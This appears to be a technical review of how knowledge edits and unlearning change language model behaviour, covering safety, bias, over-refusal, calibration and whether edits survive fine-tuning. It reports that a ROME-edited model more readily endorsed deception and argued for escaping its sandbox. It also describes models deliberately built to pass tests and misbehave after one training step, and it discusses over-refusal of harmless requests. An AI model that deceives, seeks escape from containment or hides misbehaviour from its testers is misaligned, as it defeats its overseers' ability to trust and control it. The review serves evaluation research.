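Pope and colleagues used three sets of prompts: Persona, BOLD and TruthfulQA. Persona, from the AI company Anthropic, covers 135 categories of personality and values, such as agreeableness or a desire for power. For each Persona prompt, the model must say whether it would make a certain statement. For BOLD, the model completes the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and politics. The researchers sorted BOLD into 50 groups and TruthfulQA into 15, so a full run produces 200 hypotheses.

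### Planted differences

Pope and colleagues tested the pipeline on differences they had created themselves. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but a prompt told one to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as a Hindu or a supporter of gun rights. They did this for 36 traits, one at a time, and ran the pipeline four times for each. They then looked only at groups of prompts about the other 35 traits.

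On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with an AUC of 0.94. A separate model labelled whether each hypothesis named the planted trait, and its labels matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters' labels matched each other. At least one hypothesis named the trait in all 144 runs, and on average 65% of the hypotheses in a run did. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was the hardest trait to find, with 10% of hypotheses naming it, probably because Gemini tended not to express it even when told to.

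This is good evidence that the pipeline finds large differences and describes them correctly. But an instruction to play a character changes nearly every answer, and a weight edit usually changes far less. The AUCs for real edits were much lower.

### Ten edits with ROME

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to change ten facts in a Llama 3 8B model, one after another. One edit changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, Albania, and another changed Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%, and the locality score averaged 80%.

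The usual way to score Persona is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. By that measure the edits had almost no effect, changing the probability of agreeing by only 0.015 on average. The free-form answers changed much more. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets. It also includes an unlearned model, discussed below.

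| Edited model | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ten ROME edits | 41.0 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Llama 2 7B, Harry Potter unlearned | 0 | 10.0 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

After the ROME edits, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. When asked to complete sentences about film and television actors, it described them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards. The hypothesis that it does this had an AUC of 0.88. Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to spillover from the edited facts. That explanation fits Albania, but none of the ten edits mentions Belarus, so the model must also have been drawing on related material.

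The edited model also tended to turn personal prompts into questionnaires, with rating scales and psychiatric diagnoses, where the original had replied conversationally. The researchers suspect the question format of the edits caused this.

The most worrying changes were ethical, and the yes-or-no scores showed none of them. The edited model more readily endorsed spending every resource on changing the world, and treated deception and broken promises as acceptable means to a good end. It described confinement to a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as imprisonment, and argued for escape more often.

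However, the ethical theme has the weakest support of the three. Its hypotheses about resources, deception and escape had AUCs of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.58, close to the lowest that passed. When the judge applied them to answers from other groups of prompts, the AUCs fell to 0.56, 0.52 and 0.49, the last of which is no better than guessing.

Most hypotheses also combine several differences. The one about deception also mentions religious and psychological language, so the judge may have recognised the edited model by its psychological vocabulary rather than its ethics. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis can pass even if part of it is inaccurate, and they didn't test the themes statistically. A developer who got this result should test directly for willingness to deceive before concluding that the edit caused it.

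The experiment tested only one set of ten facts and had no control edit, so it can't show how often ROME edits have such effects. It also can't show whether a random change of the same size would have made the model produce rambling text about politics too.

### The Harry Potter case

The unlearned model in the table is a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, using gradient training rather than a closed-form edit. None of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed, even though the judge rated 400 answers for each, twice as many as in the ROME comparison. The unlearning apparently did not change the model's expressed values or personality, as intended.

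On the BOLD prompts, the unlearned model showed a mild but consistent loss (the largest AUC was 0.64). The original model usually finished a sentence with specific names and dates, while the unlearned one more often left a blank, asked the user for the missing words, or gave a vague or wrong answer. The affected subjects included religious denominations and careers in psychology, and none of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

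Yes-or-no scores were misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. The unlearned model's probability of agreeing with utilitarian statements fell by 0.089, about six times the average change after the ROME edits, yet the pipeline found no reliable difference in what the model wrote about utilitarianism.

### What the pipeline misses

A tester who had used only Persona would have found nothing wrong with the unlearned model. The pipeline can find changes that nobody listed in advance, but only if its prompts bring them out. All of its prompts are single questions with short answers, so it can't detect a model that becomes hostile or confused ten turns into a conversation.

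The results also depend on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges. For the ROME edits, an average of 29.3 hypotheses per prompt set passed with Qwen, 16.7 with GPT-5 nano and 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Because the judge isn't told which model wrote each answer, a poor judge's errors will mostly hide real differences, not create false ones. The lower counts therefore don't show that the other hypotheses were wrong, but the number that pass varies too much between judges to be a good measure of how much damage an edit did.

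The TruthfulQA results may also overstate the evidence. The set has only 817 questions, so the researchers sampled each one 20 to 100 times. The significance test treats answers to the same question as independent, so a change on a few questions could look like a change across the whole group.

Rare failures are the most serious gap. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share f of the edited model's answers and never in the original's. Even a perfect judge has to guess on all the other answers, so the AUC is 0.5 + f/2. The lowest AUC that passed on Persona after the ROME edits was about 0.586, so a new behaviour would have to appear in about 17% of the answers in a group to pass. If an edited model gave dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers, the 20 answers that GPT-5 reads would have only a 2% chance of including an example. The pipeline can therefore find common changes, but testers need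 targeted or adversarial prompts to look for rare ones.

### Safety after many knowledge edits

Some changes are predictable enough to test directly. Li, Liu and colleagues measured how many factual edits a model can take. Two of their tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, measured safety. ToxiGen checks whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones. They concluded that even a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety.

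The best evidence of such changes comes from the chat version of Llama2-7B. After 100 edits with MEMIT, its TruthfulQA score had fallen from 30.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU score had fallen only from 45.2% to 44.9%. Models that had collapsed completely scored about 24% on TruthfulQA, so the edited model had lost most of its advantage over them. After 20 edits, its TruthfulQA score was still 30.0% with MEMIT and 29.1% with ROME, a loss of at most nine of the 817 questions.

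The content of the edits may explain part of the fall in TruthfulQA scores. The edits came from CounterFact, so the researchers inserted 100 false statements into the model before testing its truthfulness. But scores also fell after orthogonalization, which inserts no facts.

The ToxiGen scores are harder to use. Many of the collapsed models scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if each model gave the same answer to every question. After 100 ROME edits, a Mistral model scored zero on MMLU, but its ToxiGen score had risen from 42.5% to 56.7%. A tester who saw only the ToxiGen score would have thought the model had become better at recognising hate speech.

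Neither test includes a request for harmful help, so these results don't show whether the edited models would still refuse one. A tester who adds such requests has to check first that the model's answers make sense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions and then sent it harmful requests. The fine-tuned model often replied with a single character, and Llama Guard, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe, marked many of those replies unsafe. The safety score therefore made the model look dangerous when it had actually lost its ability to answer.

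Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that conclusions changed with the benchmark and the judge. A judge that checks for refusals often disagrees with one that checks for harmful content, because a model can respond to a dangerous request without either refusing or providing anything harmful. The study tested fine-tuned models, but the same judges would have the same weaknesses after a closed-form edit.

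### Bias

Even a single edit may make a model more biased on unrelated subjects. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used ROME to write one prejudiced sentence into Llama 3 8B, such as that people who do poorly in maths are female. They then tested the model on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. One question states that a woman and a man were late for a meeting and asks for the secretary's gender. The right answer is that there isn't enough information.

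After an edit about gender, the model gave more biased answers about gender and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. Its capability scores hardly changed:

| Test | Before the edit (%) | After a biased ROME edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.4 | 62.0 |
| Natural Questions | 35.8 | 35.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| NLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 85.0 | 85.4 |

The size of the effect varied widely. Across five sentences about gender, the bias scores had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points, depending on the category.

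It is also unclear whether prejudice increased. Chen and colleagues counted every answer as biased unless it amounted to "unknown", so a model that had only become more willing to guess would get a higher bias score, even if its guesses went against the stereotype. The edit could easily have this effect, because it teaches the model to give a definite answer to a question that has none. Counting stereotyped and anti-stereotyped guesses separately would help to distinguish these explanations, as would running BBQ after a ROME edit that inserts a neutral fact. Under either explanation, the edit changed how the model answers questions about people, and the four capability tests did not detect the change.

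### Refusal of harmless requests

An edit that strengthens refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests too. XSTest, a common test for this, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. For example, a prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a rank-one edit that reverses the usual projection. Where a projection removes the refusal direction s from a matrix W, this edit adds to it:

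W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average row of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, the edit moves the layer's output by α(w̄ᵀx) along s. Because w̄ is not specific to harmful requests, the edit also pushes the model towards refusal on harmless inputs where w̄ᵀx is positive, and away from refusal where it is negative. The paper nevertheless reports that the edited models refused more harmful prompts and still complied with most harmless ones.

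Two methods can be compared fairly only at the same level of protection, because a stronger edit usually makes a model refuse more of everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) adjusted two weight edits until the edited models refused about the same share of harmful requests. One edit was weight steering, which adds the difference between two fine-tuned versions of a model to the weights. The other was the paper's own method, which changes only a small circuit within the model. The models edited with weight steering almost always refused significantly more harmless requests.

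*WAQS* (2026) subtracts the log-probability that a response opens with compliance from the log-probability that it opens with a refusal, which can reveal a shift before any refusal occurs. On harmless instructions, the unedited model averaged −13.2, or odds of about one in 540,000. *WAQS* accepted averages up to −12 when tuning its edits. This limit would stop a general drift towards refusal, but because it applies to an average, it could miss a sharp change on a few subjects, which a count of refusals by subject would catch.

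### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. An edit can widen this gap without changing any of the model's answers.

A related test measures whether the model is more confident when it is right. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averages those rates to get the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better. According to *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026), a long series of edits raised the AURC by 0.107 on CounterFact facts, compared with 0.005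 for a matched control. That is a rise of nearly 11 percentage points in the average error rate across the cutoffs. In Mistral-7B, the AURC rose by 0.090, compared with 0.004 for the control. Increases this large make the model's confidence a much worse guide to which answers need checking.

These edits used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights by gradient descent, so a projection or a ROME edit might affect confidence differently. A developer can measure both quantities with almost no extra computation, using the option probabilities that a likelihood-scored benchmark already produces.

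### Other languages

BOLD, BBQ, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen are all in English, so the results above don't measure how an edited model behaves in other languages, such as Hindi or Portuguese. A developer who extracts a toxic direction from English sentences may find one that tracks English swear words, and removing it could leave insults in other languages untouched. The edit could also do more damage in languages the model knows less well. Compression to 4 bits had that effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost points on a multilingual exam but none on MMLU. However, that result concerns capability after a different kind of change, so safety edits would need to be tested separately.

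The simplest test is to translate the harmful requests, harmless requests and bias questions, then compare the original and edited models separately in each language. Pope and colleagues' pipeline could also run on translated prompts, since the model it uses to group them is multilingual. The judge would have to be able to detect changes of tone or content in each language, and a tester could check this first by planting a known difference in each one.

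## Fine-tuning the edited model

All the tests so far measure an edited model as its developer leaves it, but anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and companies often fine-tune one model for several products. Fine-tuning can help show whether the edited model learns a new, harmless task as well as the original does, whether the edit survives the training, and whether harmless abilities that the edit damaged come back. These results are easy to confuse. For example, if an edited model hardly changes during training, the edit looks durable, but the model may have become bad at learning.

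### Same answers, different training

A developer can't answer these questions by examining the model's outputs before training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can't guarantee how it will behave after even one training step, no matter how many questions the tester asks.

The proof uses two consecutive linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, so the two versions of the model give the same answer to every prompt. But how training changes each layer depends on the other layer, so the two versions learn differently.

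An example with one input and two weights shows how large the difference can be. Let the output be w₂w₁x with x = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1. One gradient step of size 0.01 to lower the output reduces each weight by 0.01 times the other. The first pair becomes (0.99, 0.99), with an output of about 0.98, and the second becomes (9.999, 0), with an output of 0. In a large network, an adversary can choose A so that a step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer to an unrelated prompt.

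Bakman and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to pass the usual tests but misbehave after one gradient step on 32 ordinary instructions. In the honesty test, the altered Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2%. In the privacy test, it revealed none of the supposedly removed facts about fictional authors before the step and all of them after. The unaltered Llama hardly changed, and neither did the altered one when the step used GSM8K math problems instead.

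The researchers built these models on purpose and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. Nobody designs a safety edit to fail this way, so most edited models are probably far less fragile. But the proof means that a developer has to train the model to find out how it responds, and the GSM8K result means that its response to one training set doesn't reliably predict its response to others.

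### Measuring whether a model still learns

A fair test trains the original and edited models on the same examples for the same number of steps and repeats each run with several random seeds. Each model needs its own tuned learning rate, because an edit can change how strongly the weights respond to training, as in the two-weight example. The task should be unrelated to the edit, and the original model should perform poorly on it before training. Otherwise, a low final score may reflect knowledge that the edit removed rather than a reduced ability to learn.

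The final score alone can miss slower learning. Suppose both models start at 50% accuracy and approach 90%, with a score of 90 − 40e^(−n/τ) after n examples, where τ is 500 for the original and 1,000 for the edited model:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 500 examples | 75.3% | 65.7% |
| Score after 5,000 examples | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Examples needed to reach 80% | 693 | 1,386 |

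The edited model needs twice as much data as the original to reach the same score, but a test after 5,000 examples would hardly show this. Testers should therefore record the whole learning curve and report how many extra examples the edited model needs.

A model can also learn a new task at the expense of old ones. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) therefore reports both each model's average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning and the change in its average score on five older benchmarks.

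Tests of unlearning need an extra control because ordinary training can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found this in models given extended training on general web text. A tester could train a copy of the original model on neutral text for as many steps as the unlearning took, then compare the unlearned model with both the original and this copy.

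### What studies have found about learning

Direct evidence is scarce. Shi, Xu and colleagues wrote in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) that plasticity, usually defined as a network's ability to keep learning, "remains unexplored" in machine unlearning.

The most direct comparison comes from Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*. They used gradient training to remove facts about real people from two models, then fine-tuned the original and unlearned versions on four tasks. The tasks were sorting news by topic (AGNews), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and GSM8K. The unlearning methods included RMU and three others. GD raises the loss on the removed facts and lowers it on retained ones, KLUE does the same but updates only the neurons most closely linked to the facts,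 and NPO treats the removed answers as ones the model should avoid. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs:

| Model | AGNews (%) | SST-2 (%) | QQP (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 86.7 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 40.9 |
| GD | 80.9 | 89.3 | 84.2 | 34.4 |
| RMU | 78.1 | 87.4 | 83.1 | 34.0 |
| KLUE | 80.1 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 35.7 |
| NPO | 82.3 | 90.9 | 83.7 | 36.3 |
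| Qwen3-4B, original | 87.9 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 83.0 |
| GD | 83.6 | 91.5 | 86.6 | 71.9 |
| RMU | 81.6 | 90.9 | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| KLUE | 82.8 | 91.2 | 88.2 | 75.4 |
| NPO | 85.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 76.9 |

Every unlearned model did worse than its original on every task, by 2.8 to 12.0 points. AGNews has 7,600 test questions, so sampling error can't explain gaps of several points there. RMU changes only a few layers, yet it had the lowest AGNews score with both models, so changing fewer weights doesn't guarantee that a model will learn normally.

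The results are less conclusive about why the scores fell. Instruction-tuned models can already solve some GSM8K problems, so part of that gap may be skill the models lost during unlearning. Li, Tao and colleagues also report trying several learning rates when they tried to restore the removed facts, but they don't report doing so for the new tasks. A rate that suits the original model may not suit the unlearned ones.

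The evidence on closed-form edits comes from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), which inserted up to 10,000 facts into GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama2 7B, mainly with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and then fine-tuned the models on common-sense reasoning. After fine-tuning, edited models scored lower than unedited ones, by an average of 6.0% with LoRA and 14.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. With full fine-tuning, editing lowered Llama2's score by 37.3% but raised GPT2-XL's very slightly. Inserting thousands of facts is a much larger change than a typical safety edit, and the study did not test projections or ablations.

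### When resistance to relearning comes from poor learning

Some developers train a model to resist attempts to bring removed knowledge back, which can make it worse at learning in general. In a small experiment in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), the defence seemed to prevent the model from learning a harmless task. The model's loss on general text stayed stable, so perplexity would not have revealed the problem. But *Representation Noising* (2024) found that a Llama 2 chat model with a different defence could still learn harmless text-generation tasks. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports making RMU more robust to fine-tuning on six tasks without lowering accuracy on them.

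Li, Tao and colleagues traced one cause to the way such defences protect other knowledge. During the defence, a developer trains the model briefly, as a later user might, then adjusts it so that the removed facts stay hidden and its other predictions stay close to those of a reference model. If the reference is the model before the brief training, the adjustment also undoes harmless learning. The researchers instead proposed Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), which first trains the reference model in the same way.

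The difference follows from the gradient of the KL divergence. If p is the adjusted model's distribution over next tokens and q is the reference's, the gradient with respect to the raw token scores is p − q. Write q₀ for the reference before the brief training and q₁ for the reference after it. Then

(p − q₀) − (p − q₁) = q₁ − q₀

The right-hand side is exactly what the brief training changed. The old reference adds a pull that undoes this change, and the updated reference does not.

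The researchers tested both references on Llama-3.2-3B after using GD to remove facts about fictional authors. They varied how strongly the defence held the model to its reference. "Recovery" in the table is the overlap with the true answers, as a percentage, after someone retrains the model on a tenth of the removed facts and tests it on the rest:

| Strength | Recovery, old reference | AGNews (%), old reference | Recovery, updated reference | AGNews (%), updated reference |
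|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4 | 82.0 | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 81.4 | 42.9 | 82.6 |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 80.3 | 30.1 | 83.7 |
| 1 | 23.9 | 78.9 | 25.0 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 74.4 | 11.3 | 84.6 |

Answers to the wrong questions get an overlap of about 20 on this test, so the scores in the last row show only that the facts did not return. With the old reference, the more the model resisted, the worse it learned the new task, but with the updated one it resisted about as well and still learned the task. A developer who measured only recovery would have rated the two defences nearly equal.

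### Whether the edit survives

Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether edits last. Across 254 configurations, they varied the model, the editing method, the number of edits and the type of fine-tuning. The table shows the share of 1,000 ZsRE edits that worked before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions:

| Model and editor | Before (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
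|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

According to the paper's text, the largest decrease was from 93.23% to 50.45%, for AlphaEdit on Llama2 with LoRA. However, the full fine-tuning column has larger decreases, including a fall to 24.36% for the same edits. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, came within about 3 points of LoRA in these six cases.

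The researchers list four exceptions in which fine-tuning left the success rate about the same or raised it. Three involved MEMIT and full fine-tuning on GPT2-XL, where the rate rose by up to 3.4 points. The researchers suggest that some edits had been blocking others and that fine-tuning removed the obstacle. One edit was meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated questions, it answered "English".

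When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model doesn't always return to its original answer. In one case, an edited model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars had worked was Philadelphia. Fine-tuning changed it to London, but the answer before the edit was Paris. The results for Llama2 after full fine-tuning suggest that this was common. On CounterFact, where an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to between 48% and 49%, which is about chance. The unedited model scored 20% on a set of these prompts, so fine-tuning had not simply restored the old facts and had probably damaged the model's recall more generally.

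Fine-tuning can make some edits fail and others start working, so Cheng and colleagues also report an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. The measure is useful, but some of the published values can't be right. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, the success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97% after LoRA fine-tuning, so at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed. The reported flip ratio is only 25.27%.

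Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well inserted facts and facts already in the model survived fine-tuning. They edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, in which a trained network computes the weight changes. They then fine-tuned the edited model on web text, simple factual statements, film-review classification or instructions. Inserted facts generally disappeared more often than facts already in the model, and results were similar in Llama3-8B. ROME's edits survived best when the training data were short factual statements like the edits themselves, so the format of the later data matters as well as the amount.

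Recall of the native facts tested also fell, from 100% before editing to about 80% afterwards, and stayed near 80% through the later training. Fine-tuning an edited model could therefore remove the edit without repairing the damage. However, fine-tuning the unedited model left a similar share of native facts intact, so the edit may make little difference to how many remain after fine-tuning.

Later edits can undo earlier ones too. When Shi and colleagues removed groups of training images from image classifiers one after another, later removals worked less well and some earlier ones were reversed. For a linear model, they show that repeated gradient ascent multiplies any component along a shared direction by at least 1 + ρ each time, where ρ depends on the data and step size. With ρ = 0.05, 40 removals would multiply it by at least 7. To keep the weights from growing without limit, later updates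 must either stop changing that direction or reverse earlier changes. Their evidence doesn't cover language models or closed-form edits.

These results all concern inserted facts or training-based removals. Fine-tuning a model after a projection can make its weights write along the removed direction again, so a developer has to test separately whether each projection persists.

### Freezing the edited layers

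Wen and Zhang tested whether freezing the layers that hold an edit protects it, using GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. After editing layer 1, they trained only the layers above a chosen point. Inserted facts survived better as that point moved up, and survived as well as native facts when only the layers after the 40th were trainable. In a second experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained five consecutive layers at a time. Retention was lowest when the five were centred on layer 10.

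Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with AlphaEdit on Llama2. Of 1,000 CounterFact edits, 90.6% still worked after the researchers trained every layer, compared with 60.3% after they trained only the unedited layers and 57.8% after they trained only the edited ones. They explain that training fewer layers forces larger changes to each one, which disrupts edits that depend on several layers working together.

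The comparison may rest on a mistake, though. The paper's results for training every layer, 98.00% after 100 edits and 90.55% after 1,000, are identical to those it reports elsewhere for GPT2-XL. Its other results for Llama2 with the same editor and facts are much lower. LoRA and DoRA left 61% to 66% of the edits working after 100 edits and 52% to 57% after 1,000, and full fine-tuning left 48% to 49% in both cases. Freezing the edited layers left 72% and 60.3%, more than any of these methods at the same number of edits, so the two studies would agree if these lower figures are the right comparison.

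Freezing only the edited layers gives the edit little protection. If training changes the layers below them, the prompt produces a different key from the one the edit was written for, and the edit may fail even though its weights are unchanged. Freezing everything up to and including the edited layers avoids this but leaves fewer parameters to train.

### Whether a lost ability returns

An edit can remove a harmless ability either by destroying the underlying information or by leaving it in the weights but stopping the model from using it. Quick recovery during fine-tuning suggests that the information is still there, because a small change could restore access to many lost facts at once. Slow recovery suggests that the information was destroyed and the model has to learn each fact again.

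The test works best when the tester retrains the model on some of the lost facts and measures recovery on the others. In their repair experiments on knowledge holes, Ko and colleagues trained models on the same questions the models had failed, so the improvement could have come from learning those answers from scratch.

Li, Tao and colleagues separated the two sets. Their facts about fictional authors were a removal target, but the facts are harmless, so they are a reasonable model for lost harmless knowledge. The table gives the overlap with the true answers for Qwen3-4B, which scored 92.2 before unlearning:

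| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth of the facts | After general instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 20.0 | 44.8 | 21.6 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 89.1 | 20.9 |
| KLUE | 19.4 | 44.4 | 22.9 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 18.8 | 19.2 |

All four models seemed to have lost the facts, with scores no better than those of mismatched answers. But after retraining on a tenth of the facts, the RMU model could answer nearly all the other questions. The full set had only 40 questions, so such a small number of examples could hardly have taught it the rest, and most of the information must still have been in the weights.

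Fine-tuning recovered none of the facts the NPO model had been edited to forget, which is consistent with those facts having been destroyed. A general failure to learn is a less likely explanation, because the model learned AGNews better than the other three did. NPO also did the most damage to retained facts about real people. Qwen's accuracy on these fell from 81.1% to 55.0% with NPO, and to between 69% and 73% with the other methods. But a different training set or learning rate might still have recovered the forgotten facts.

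Quick recovery during fine-tuning doesn't prove that the edit only suppressed the lost facts. A projection deletes the row vector rᵀW from a weight matrix W, but adding one outer product can put it back, and a model with plenty of related knowledge may need few examples to learn a suitable replacement. As a control, a tester can teach the same model invented facts of the same kind. If the lost facts return after 50 examples and the invented ones take 500, the model probably kept some trace of the lost ones.

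The same reasoning applies to hazardous knowledge. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) found that models often retain supposedly unlearned information in a form that is easy to recover. The method in *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) lost much of its protection after a little ordinary instruction training, which the paper interprets as a sign of suppression. If abilities lost as collateral damage also recover quickly, a short repair may be enough, but the same training could bring back the hazardous knowledge too.

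### Testing throughout the run

A test at the end of fine-tuning doesn't show whether an edit failed at step 50 or lasted 400 steps. A single early test can also mislead. Li, Tao and colleagues tracked three unlearned models as they learned AGNews. The model with full UMU was behind the one with GD alone at step 20, but it was ahead by step 50 and finished 3.1 points higher. The third model, which had the defence with the old reference, finished last.

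Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, introduced a framework that tests a model every 100 steps over 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Safety is the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The framework multiplies the two at each step and combines the results into a tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

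The published values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying safety by capability before integrating matters because multiplying their averages can give a positive score to a model that was never safe and capable at the same time. If a model is perfectly safe but useless for half the run, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the other half, its average safety and capability are both 0.5. The product of those averages is 0.25, but the integral of the product is zero.

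TAR is a defence that trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its unlearning. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B had an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144. It ranked last of eleven models on the combined score, TRI, which is given as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. A safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. The high safety score is therefore probably also a result of the model's collapse, with the model failing to give usable answers at all.

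Smaller differences in TRI mean little because each benchmark had only 100 questions, which gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of up to 5 points. For example, another defended version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that scores sometimes recovered temporarily during training. Sampling noise could account for some of that recovery, and a larger test at each step would show how much. The same schedule would work for a harmless fine-tuning run, with a new task replacing the adversarial data and the adjacent set added to the tests.

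The *TamperBench* (2026) toolkit searches systematically over training settings, which reduces the risk that an edit looks durable only because the tester chose a poor learning rate. *ShieldBench* measures how well safety interventions persist under realistic use, and covers several kinds of weight edit, including AlphaEdit. It found that persistence depends critically on the geometry of the weights. It tests each model with both greedy decoding and random sampling. Sampling matters after fine-tuning because an unwanted answer can become much more likely without becoming the most likely one, and greedy decoding would not show that change.

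## Signs of damage inside the model

Behavioural tests can only find damage that their prompts reveal. Measurements of the weights and activations can point to possible damage in subjects that no test covers, and developers can make some of these predictions before the edit. The evidence comes almost entirely from trained unlearning, and it doesn't yet show how well an internal change predicts a loss that users would notice.

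### How TRIAGE measures an edit

Ataee and Triantafillou introduced TRIAGE in September 2026 to find which parts of a model's knowledge an edit affects. It compares the original and edited models on forget, adjacent and generic text. For edits meant to remove hazardous knowledge, the forget text covers biosecurity and cybersecurity, the adjacent text covers general bioscience and programming, and the generic text is WikiText.

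The main measure, Concept Fisher (CoFi), records how strongly the loss on a set of texts C responds to each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ(C; θ) = (1/|C|) Σ (∂L(x; θ)/∂θᵢ)²

The sum runs over the texts x in C, and L is the model's loss on a text. Squaring keeps opposite effects from cancelling. If raising a weight increases the loss on one text at a rate of 2 and lowers it on another at the same rate, the average gradient is zero but Fᵢ is 4. TRIAGE calculates this for every weight in the attention and MLP matrices, before and after the edit, and reports the relative change:

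ΔCoFi(C) = ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖ × 100%

θ′ is the edited weights. Concept Hessian (CHess) applies the same comparison to curvature, which is the average of ∂²L/∂θᵢ² over the texts. The curvature account of damage uses the Hessian to estimate a loss in advance, whereas TRIAGE uses only the Hessian's diagonal and measures how much the edit changed it.

Even the diagonal is too expensive to compute exactly, so TRIAGE estimates it with a vector z of random signs, +1 or −1. Multiplying the Hessian H by z and then multiplying entry i by zᵢ gives

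zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼHᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over every j other than i. Averaged over many random vectors, the sum cancels and leaves Hᵢᵢ. TRIAGE gets Hz from the difference between the gradients at θ + 0.001z and θ − 0.001z, and normally uses four vectors per batch of text.

The adjacency gap is ΔCoFi on forget text minus ΔCoFi on adjacent text. A positive gap means that the edit changed the model more on its target than on nearby material. TRIAGE then classifies the edit by applying these rules in order:

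1. The edit is a no-op if ΔCoFi is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
2. It is globally destructive if ΔCoFi on generic text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two values.
3. It is partially localized if ΔCoFi is lower on adjacent text than on forget text.
4. Otherwise, it is collateral dominant.

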